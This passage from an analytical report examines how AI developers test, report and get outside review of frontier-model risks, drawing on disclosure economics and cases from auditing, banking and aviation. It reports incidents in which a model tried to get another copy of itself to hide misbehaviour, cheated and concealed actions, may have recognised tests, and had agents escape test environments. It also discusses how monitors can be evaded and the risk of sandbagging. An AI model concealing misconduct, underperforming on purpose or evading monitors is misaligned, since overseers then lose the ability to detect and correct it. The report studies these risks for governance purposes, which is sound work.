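A release test may also reveal little about internal use, where a model can work for long periods with access to company systems. OpenAI found incidents when it monitored such use, and shared them with METR. In some, a model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

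The harm such a model could do depends heavily on the company's controls. The AI Security Institute found that monitors given only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors also given its reasoning. The same model would therefore be more dangerous at a company that monitored only its actions. METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't establish whether a model has learned to evade its monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

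The attack on Hugging Face illustrates this dependence on controls. A high score on the hacking test would have shown what OpenAI's agents could do if they escaped the test environment, but whether they could escape also depended on how well OpenAI had sealed it.

### How developers allow for these errors

Developers know about most of these problems and have reasonable replies. One is to leave a safety margin wide enough that moderate errors don't matter. METR used this reasoning for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had an estimated time horizon of 162 minutes. The true figure could have been between 75 and 350 minutes, but METR considered the model a low-risk step at either end of that range.

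A margin like this protects against somewhat weak prompts, small samples and debatable scoring. It offers little protection if the model deliberately underperforms or the test measures the wrong skill, because the error could be any size. The margin also shrinks as models improve. For Sol, one scoring choice changed the estimate more than twentyfold, enough to use up most margins.

A margin measured for one model may also not hold for the next. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers often watch for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the gap between them is long enough for a test to catch the weaker abilities first, and nobody can reliably predict that gap. On 9 July, OpenAI placed Sol below its Critical threshold for hacking. Four weeks later, it could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold.

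Developers also combine several kinds of evidence, which is the best response to evaluation awareness if the methods don't share the same weakness. Readings of a model's internal activity don't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI also takes real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the last reply. It found very little reasoning about grading or monitoring in these replays, which suggests that they seem much more like real use than most tests do. But replays of ordinary chats are unlikely to show how a model would behave in rare situations where it could do great damage.

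METR is somewhat reassured by the misbehaviour that OpenAI caught. Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring detected it, so it would probably also detect something worse. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. This is sensible, but it makes the evidence hard to use, because a later clean result could mean either that OpenAI had fixed the problem or that it could no longer detect it.

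The remaining option is to treat uncertain cases as dangerous. The GPT-5.6 models exceeded the levels OpenAI had set on three of its four tests of help for beginners, and two of those tests may be saturated. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High capability without claiming to have proved that the models would help a beginner make a weapon. Anthropic took the same approach to known weapons with Claude Opus 5.5. This approach deals well with weak elicitation, saturated tests and doubtful stand-ins, because the developer no longer needs the test to show that the model is safe. But it also burdens legitimate users. Sol's hacking safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they also interfere with harmless work.

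Precaution can't help with a danger that nobody has thought of, and it assumes that the safeguards work. It also leaves the developer to judge whether the model belongs in a higher risk category. OpenAI treated Sol as High as a precaution, but it still had to decide whether Sol was Critical. It decided that Sol was not, because the model fell short on three biology tests and never completed an attack on well-defended software. Those results could be wrong for any of the same reasons, and OpenAI did not take the same precaution when it made this second decision.

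## How do a developer's interests shape what it reports?

A finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached Critical would have delayed OpenAI and probably reduced its sales. Every developer that assesses its own product has this kind of interest in the result. It can protect itself without lying, by publishing the tests that went well and withholding the others. But economists have a well-known argument that withholding results shouldn't work.

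### Why silence should give a bad result away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, a sensible buyer expects exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer expects an empty box. The seller therefore does best to print the true number, however small. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year in *Good News and Bad News*. Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, calls this the "unraveling result".

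Suppose five developers have models with risks from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous). Customers prefer safer models, and at first they assume that if a developer doesn't report its model's risk, the risk is average.

| Developers still silent | Risk that customers assume | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

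Each time the safer developers report their risks, the average risk among the silent ones rises, until only the riskiest developer is silent and others can infer that it is the riskiest. If AI developers behaved this way, governments would need to ban false statements but wouldn't have to require reports.

Grossman's rule also applies to vague statements. Anthropic wrote that its measures "do not show" that AI had doubled the speed of its research for a sustained period. Without an exact figure, a reader who followed the rule would assume that the speedup was just under twofold.

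### Why the argument often fails for AI

Unraveling requires that disclosure do almost no harm to the developer. Suppose that disclosing hurts a developer as much as 0.75 points of extra risk would. The developer with a risk of 4 gains only 0.5 points by disclosing, so it stays silent, as does the riskiest developer. If the harm equals 1.6 points, only the safest developer discloses.

A test score is easy to publish, but a detailed report may help attackers or competitors. Dranove and Jin write that a seller may also hesitate to publish a good result for fear of having to publish a worse one later. A developer that reports a demanding test for one model will face questions if it drops the test for the next.

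The audience must also be able to check what the company says. Grossman sets aside claims like a doctor's "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. A claim that a model doesn't "significantly" help a novice make a weapon is similarly vague. For products whose quality is hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty, since a buyer can easily tell when a car breaks down. A warranty would work poorly for an engineered epidemic, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns and victims might never prove that its model was involved.

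A developer with a bad result can benefit from staying silent if customers don't know that it has a result to hide. Suppose that five more developers have run no tests, that their average risk is 3, and that customers can't distinguish them from developers that are hiding results. If the developers with risks of 4 and 5 stay silent too, the average risk of the silent group is (5 × 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 7, or about 3.4, so the developer with a risk of 4 looks safer than if it had reported its result.

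This condition fails most badly when a developer uses a model internally, because outsiders may not know that the model exists. A legal duty to disclose can make the problem worse by giving companies a reason not to look for risks. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. SB 53 has this weakness because it doesn't specify how often a developer must assess its models.

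People also tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could share information with another or withhold it. Players shared good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone who buys vegetables every week gets this feedback, but a legislator who reads reassuring findings about biological weapons may get none for decades, until there is an attack.

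The condition that buyers will pay for better quality is probably the one that fits AI worst. A hospital that buys a model to summarise patients' notes has little commercial reason to pay more for one that is less useful to terrorists. Most of the people at risk aren't customers, so a developer may not lose sales by staying silent, even if everyone understands what the silence means.

Whole industries can also withhold information about harm. Dranove and Jin explain that every cigarette maker was reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. AI companies have been more open, since several talk publicly about catastrophe. They have more reason to avoid comparisons that would make customers doubt AI in general than to keep quiet about catastrophe.

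*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies this research to AI markets, noting that companies can choose flattering content for voluntary model cards and that hiding or obscuring information is profitable unless enforceable rules prevent it. A missing result is therefore most suspicious when other developers routinely publish the same one and the company has no obvious security reason to withhold it. If no developer publishes a result, its absence from one system card is little reason for suspicion.

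### Reasons to reassure and reasons to alarm

Most of a developer's financial interests favour reassuring reports about risk. Customers want a product that will stay available, and investors want the company to be able to sell it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. A company that has seen this happen has a reason to describe its next model in less alarming terms.

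Fear of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to report less. California's attorney general has quoted OpenAI's disclosures in his case against the company. Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that companies without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand the risk. They suggested a safe harbour, a rule that information a company reports promptly can't be used against it. Companies would report more under such a rule, but if it were badly drafted, a careless company could escape liability by reporting what it had done.

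Developers can also profit from reporting danger. Anthropic claimed that Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws, some in runs that cost under $50 each. This warning to banks is also excellent advertising to companies that sell security software. The same ability often makes a model both dangerous and useful, so a developer can't easily describe the danger without promoting the model.

A developer might also exaggerate danger to get rules that its rivals would struggle to follow. Dranove and Jin note that economists have long debated whether licensing protects the public or keeps out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, rejected this and pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies from its main requirements.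 This is a good answer to the charge of harming start-ups but a weaker one for large rivals, because a company that already publishes long reports has less to do when the law requires them.

A company that exaggerated danger to burden its rivals would presumably lobby for strict rules. The Future of Life Institute found a different pattern at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring statements about safety didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. The institute isn't a neutral judge of those positions, but anyone can compare a company's lobbying with its warnings.

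### Why an admission is usually stronger evidence

People tend to believe a statement that hurts the speaker, and American courts admit some second-hand evidence for this reason. The reasoning depends on how often someone would make the statement if it were false.

A developer's alarm can change the estimated risk far more than its reassurance, even if most alarms are false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hypothetical models are dangerous. Developers of dangerous models admit the danger 30% of the time, developers of safe models raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and the rest reassure the public. The public then hears 30 true alarms and 45 false ones, so an alarm raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 40%. It also hears 70 false reassurances and 855 true ones, so a reassurance lowers the estimate only to 7.6%.

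A developer's admission that its model is dangerous is useful evidence only if a company with a safe model would rarely make it. Suppose that raising the alarm has become good publicity, and developers with safe models do it 30% of the time, as often as those with dangerous ones. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, there will be 30 true alarms and 270 false ones. The chance that a model is dangerous is then 10% after an alarm, the same as before it.

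Admissions of danger are therefore most convincing when the developer gives something up by acting on them. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave up a planned release when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions don't prove the danger was as great as the companies claimed. A developer without enough computing power to serve every customer would lose less by restricting access, and a limited release can make a product more desirable.

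The same statement can also be against a company's interest with one audience and in its interest with another. When Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had serious weaknesses in biology, it was admitting the product's limits to scientific customers. But it also used those weaknesses to argue that the model was below its CB-2 threshold, so regulators needed to check the claim as much as any other reassurance.

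Companies can also admit small faults to make their larger claims more believable. A system card may be honest about a model's tendency to exaggerate its achievements, but that is little evidence of the quality of the biological tests a few pages later. Disclosure is also weaker evidence of openness when an incident is already public. By the time OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the victim had announced the break-in, so OpenAI could no longer keep it secret. OpenAI's account still helped explain how the attack happened.

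A developer's reassurance still has some value, because a company with good controls will often have good news to report. The reassurance is stronger when it includes details that others could disprove if they were wrong.

### Late, missing and thin reports

In 2025, the disputes were often about whether a developer had published a report at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without one. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) gave the company's explanation that the release was "experimental" and that Google had tested the model. Google published a short report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it wouldn't publish one because the model wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, then said the company had tested the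 model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published the model card in late August.

These answers may all be true. GPT-4.1 could well have been less dangerous than models that OpenAI had already assessed. But each company decided for itself whether its release needed a report, and Google's "experimental" label did not change what users could do with the model. California's SB 53 has since removed some of this discretion, because it has no exception for experimental releases.

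A report that arrives on time can also be hard to interpret if the company has changed its measures. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, describe how Google changed its cyber threshold before releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Under its February 2025 policy, a model reached the threshold if it significantly helped with serious attacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. In September, Google replaced this with a test of whether the model gave enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

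Google also introduced harder hacking challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 older ones, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models, but none of the 13 new ones. Google said it had expected the old challenges to become inadequate as models improved.

The old challenges were nearly saturated, which is a good reason for new ones but doesn't explain the new definition. An outsider with data on attacks could at least try to check a tenfold fall in cost, but would find it much harder to judge what counts as enough extra harm. Watchorn and Frederiksen think Gemini 3 Pro may have crossed Google's original threshold. They concede that developers can make such changes in good faith, but complain that outsiders can't tell a safer model from a reclassified one. Google could have addressed this complaint by also reporting whether the model crossed the threshold under the old definition.

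By 2026, companies were publishing more, and the disputes had shifted to what they published, such as whether Anthropic had clarified its CB-2 threshold or revised it, and whether OpenAI's technical report gave California's attorney general enough information. Late reporting was still a problem. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models months after the first of the tests involved. A delay like that may mean that a company hid an incident or that it hadn't noticed one, and readers can't tell which from the report's date.

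A longer report is not necessarily more candid. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation appears safe by publishing information or meeting formal measures that do little to reduce harm. It suggests checking a model card against the developer's usage policy and licence. If the card describes a risk as minor but the licence prohibits any use related to it, someone at the company was more concerned about the risk than the card indicates.

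### How outsiders have scored disclosure

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on sharing information in its summer 2026 index. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral received a D-. xAI failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the index began.

These grades are a poor measure of how complete a company's safety reports are. Two of the ten items under this heading concern technical documents (the instructions a company gives its model and its description of how the model should behave). Most of the others cover voluntary schemes, communication about risk and lobbying. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company could therefore score better by publishing a detailed falsehood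 than by publishing nothing.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no items about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may reflect new companies and revised items. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM has fewer secrets about frontier models to protect than OpenAI does.

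### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outsiders can rarely compare an AI company's report with the truth, but researchers have done this in other industries. The best experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial there with 473 plants.

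Under the existing system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. According to their reports, 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, while Duflo and colleagues put the true figure at 59%. So auditors gave 93 of every 100 plants a clean report, and at least 52 of those 93, more than half, were breaking the limit.

For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

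An AI developer that tests its own model has an even more direct interest in the result than the auditors in Gujarat, who belonged to a separate firm, so there is no reason to expect it to report more honestly. The trial also suggests looking for results just below a limit, although AI companies publish too few numerical thresholds for anyone to find a pattern like Gujarat's.

The corruption among Gujarat's auditors came to light because a second engineer could take a reading from the same chimney. AI tests can't be checked this way, because the result depends on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to draw out what a model can do. A company could therefore understate danger by putting less effort into elicitation, without falsifying any result. There is also no evidence that AI companies misreport nearly as often as Gujarat's auditors did.

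### German banks and their own risk models

Banks must hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses on their loans. They would usually rather hold less, because capital is expensive. From 2007 Germany allowed banks to use their own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank could hold less capital.

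In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the results using records of individual loans. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems at the same bank. The banks' models understated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so if a bank predicted that 20 loans in 1,000 would default, 25 to 30 would. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than loans under the old one, but the banks held less capital against them.

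The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk even though they left it out of their reports to the supervisor.

The same comparison is possible for AI. If a developer tells a regulator that its models barely speed up its research and tells investors that they have transformed it, at least one of those accounts is misleading. The results also show that approval in advance can fail, because supervisors had examined the German models and still missed the problem. A complicated method gives its owner many small choices, and each can look reasonable to an inspector.

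Researchers could eventually measure how wrong the German banks had been because thousands of borrowers defaulted. They can't do this for an AI catastrophe that is meant never to happen. They could do it for more common events by asking developers to predict how often their safeguards will fail or their agents will leave a test environment, then checking the predictions a year later.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

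American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of its certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers. These employees check the manufacturer's designs on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them. The arrangement exists because the manufacturers have most of the experts, which is also why governments rely on AI developers.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX with software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but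 the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

Boeing had a clear interest in making MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did work on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

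An AI company's safety staff also depend for their pay and promotion on an employer that wants to release the model. A survey like Boeing's would be easy to run at an AI company, and a regulator could learn from it without seeing any technical secrets. The Boeing case also shows that an official's power to refuse approval is of little use if the official never sees the alarming result.

But this is one failure with no comparison group. Commercial flying became much safer during decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, so delegation alone can't be enough to cause a disaster. AI developers also have more freedom than Boeing had. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, while American and European AI laws let a developer release a model without waiting for approval.

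### Confidential reporting by pilots

Aviation also has a self-reporting system that works well. In 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake and had told their company, but the warning never reached TWA.

Two years later, NASA began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA pays for. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally does not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports.

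Incident reporting by pilots works because it changes what they have to gain and lose by reporting. Pilots share the danger, they get some protection by speaking up, and they send their reports to an agency that can't fine them. The reports can't show how common a mistake is, since nobody knows how many pilots kept quiet, but they can reveal a danger before it kills anyone.

Kolt and colleagues proposed a reporting scheme for AI developers that borrows from aviation and covers near misses. A company would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, so that it couldn't benefit from its rivals' honesty while hiding its own mistakes. To protect a company's reputation, the scheme could remove its name from damaging reports before sharing them with competitors and outside experts, but trusted government bodies would still see the name.

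This anonymity would be hard to preserve, because only a few companies could have lost control of several hundred agents at once, whereas thousands of pilots could have sent any one report to NASA. Confidentiality would also limit what the public could learn. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a similar arrangement for outside reviews, in which the public would learn that a review had taken place but not what it found. Developers might agree to more reviews on those terms, but the public couldn't judge whether a developer had fixed any problems the review found.

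A closer copy of the aviation system would send reports from individual engineers at every AI company to a neutral body with no power to punish. An engineer who spots a near miss has much less to lose from reporting it than the company does, and may be as worried as a pilot about what happens next time. SB 53's employee protections don't quite do this, because they cover violations and serious dangers to the public, and an engineer may not know whether a strange event in a test was either.

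## What do outside reviewers add?

Outside reviewers can examine a developer's whole case that its models are safe, and sometimes test the models too, while an engineer who reports a near miss tells people outside the company about a single event. How much reviewers add depends on what the developer shows them, who chooses the questions and who controls what they publish.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication |
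|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a developer's report | The report, often without redactions, and any further evidence the developer shares | Mostly the developer, since the reviewer responds to its argument | The developer may have a veto |
| Tests of a model from outside | A model, often before release, but little about the company | The reviewer, within a subject the two sides agree on | Depends on the agreement |
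| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, data and staff | The reviewer, within limits that vary | The reviewer, after the developer's redactions |
| Tests by government | Anything from unreleased models with safeguards removed to an ordinary customer's account | The agency, though a company that cooperates may help to set the scope | The agency, which may keep dangerous details secret |

These arrangements catch different mistakes. In the invented example of 1,000 new models, 30 dangerous models and 810 safe ones passed the developer's test, so a model that passed had a 3.6% chance of being dangerous. Suppose 10 of those 30 passed because staff reasoned badly from good evidence, and 20 because the test missed the danger. A reviewer who reads the report closely can catch at most the 10, which would lower the chance to 2.4% (20/830). Finding any of the other 20 requires different tests or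 evidence that the developer left out. If new tests also caught half of those 20, the chance would fall to 1.2% (10/820).

Outside testing is now routine at the largest developers. OpenAI has supported it since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of the model's hacking, laboratory planning, deception and ability to work independently for long periods, with testers using their own methods. But METR has pointed out that such tests can't establish whether a model has learned to evade a company's monitors. Reviewers need access to the company's internal workings to determine that.

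### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a summer 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. In its October review, METR agreed that the risk was low and judged that, on balance, Anthropic's public reasons justified the redactions.

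METR questioned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If the claim were true, a monitor that reads what the model writes should notice a complicated plot. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't specified which tasks it meant, and that the claim didn't cover simple thoughts, such as the model noticing that it was being tested or having a bad goal. Anthropic might therefore be too confident that its monitoring was reliable and that the model had no such goals. METR also thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. It considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

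Anthropic and METR both revised their documents several times during this first review. METR made the revisions easier to follow in the next one, which covered Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It sent METR a version of the report dated 11 February 2026 and a revised one on 3 March. METR reviewed the two versions separately and recommended that readers use its review of the February version, which records its initial assessment. Readers could not have judged from the later review alone how good Anthropic's case was before an outsider criticised it.

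METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about the alignment tests. The model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected there was more to find. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness more deeply.

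METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so a reviewer's agreement after release doesn't show that the decision was well supported at the time. A few weeks without a major incident are also weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that would be rare in any case.

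The third review, which METR published in May 2026, was the harshest. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field.

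Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A small sample alone can be a serious problem. If all twenty engineers in a random sample said that a model couldn't do their job, up to 14% of the company's engineers might still think it could (at the usual 95% confidence level). Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when a large speed-up before that point could also be dangerous.

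METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and wrote a second review to cover those changes. That review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, still found the support inadequate. Producing a better survey takes more time than correcting a miscounted answer.

Anthropic addressed some of the same subjects in its August 2026 risk report. It listed the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes as a limitation of its case on misalignment. It also updated its threshold for automated research and changed how it governs and reviews the reports. METR's criticism may have contributed to these changes, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that. The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer.

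In these three reviews, METR never told Anthropic that its models were more dangerous than the company claimed. It mostly showed which parts of the argument supported the conclusion. That matters for policy because Anthropic can reuse an argument for its next model, and a weak argument whose conclusion was right for Opus 4.6 might lead to a wrong conclusion about a later model.

### Private reports to four companies

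A reviewer of a single report can't tell whether other developers have the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, presents the results of an exercise that covered four companies at once. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Each also supplied private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

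METR then wrote a private report for each company. It also wrote the public report, using non-public information that the companies had approved for disclosure, its own tests, and published research such as system cards. It assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, not tied to a model's release. Regular reviews suit the risks of internal use, because a review that starts only just before release may come months after staff began using the model.

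The private reports may be the most useful part for the companies, since METR could be frank in them without revealing anything to competitors. The public sees only what the companies approved. A company could withhold an embarrassing result as well as a trade secret, and a legislator who reads only the public version cannot compare it with the private ones. METR also drew on an exercise in which outsiders tested a company's internal monitoring, and such exercises have found weaknesses.

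### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data

In METR's closest look at one company, a small team spent 11 weeks from mid-August 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Only Anthropic's staff could use its best models at that point, so outsiders with access only to the public models would have missed important evidence.

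The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, the estimate thezvi used against Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.2. METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

By a rough calculation, this comes close to Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, just under the threshold. But METR thought the overall figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.6, with the threshold well inside that range. Lorica adds that the central estimate drops to 1.4 if the calculation includes models from other companies.

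Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models hadn't reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that on her reading of the evidence and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

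This is the sharpest disagreement between METR and Anthropic so far, and it affects when Anthropic's precautions are due. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. If METR is right that the company may have reached it by July, those precautions could already have been due.

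Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Rodriguez, METR admits that the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

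Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a good reason for secrecy, since other developers could copy whatever was producing the speed-up, but it was also convenient for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Another expert reviewer with access to the unredacted evidence could settle whether METR read it correctly, and none of it would have to be published.

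### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

McCandlish said that this investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They were not given access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

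The terms on publication are the larger change. METR published another review on 20 October, of the misalignment section of the August risk report, under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers had to trust that Anthropic wouldn't have vetoed or redacted a damning review. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR finds about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing the redacted material.

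These terms followed a dispute over what reviewers could publish. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access.

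METR is so far the only organisation with this degree of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the second |

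SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. The public will therefore have the weakest guarantee of an independent account on the subject where Anthropic judged, with admitted uncertainty, that its models fall below CB-2. Biological details may well need more secrecy than figures on research speed, which would justify redactions but gives no obvious reason for a veto over the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

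Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they can investigate a few important questions thoroughly, provided that they choose the questions themselves and say which ones they didn't reach.

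### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations and a different task for each. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that it will assess:

- that training didn't reward models for subverting control;
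- that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour;
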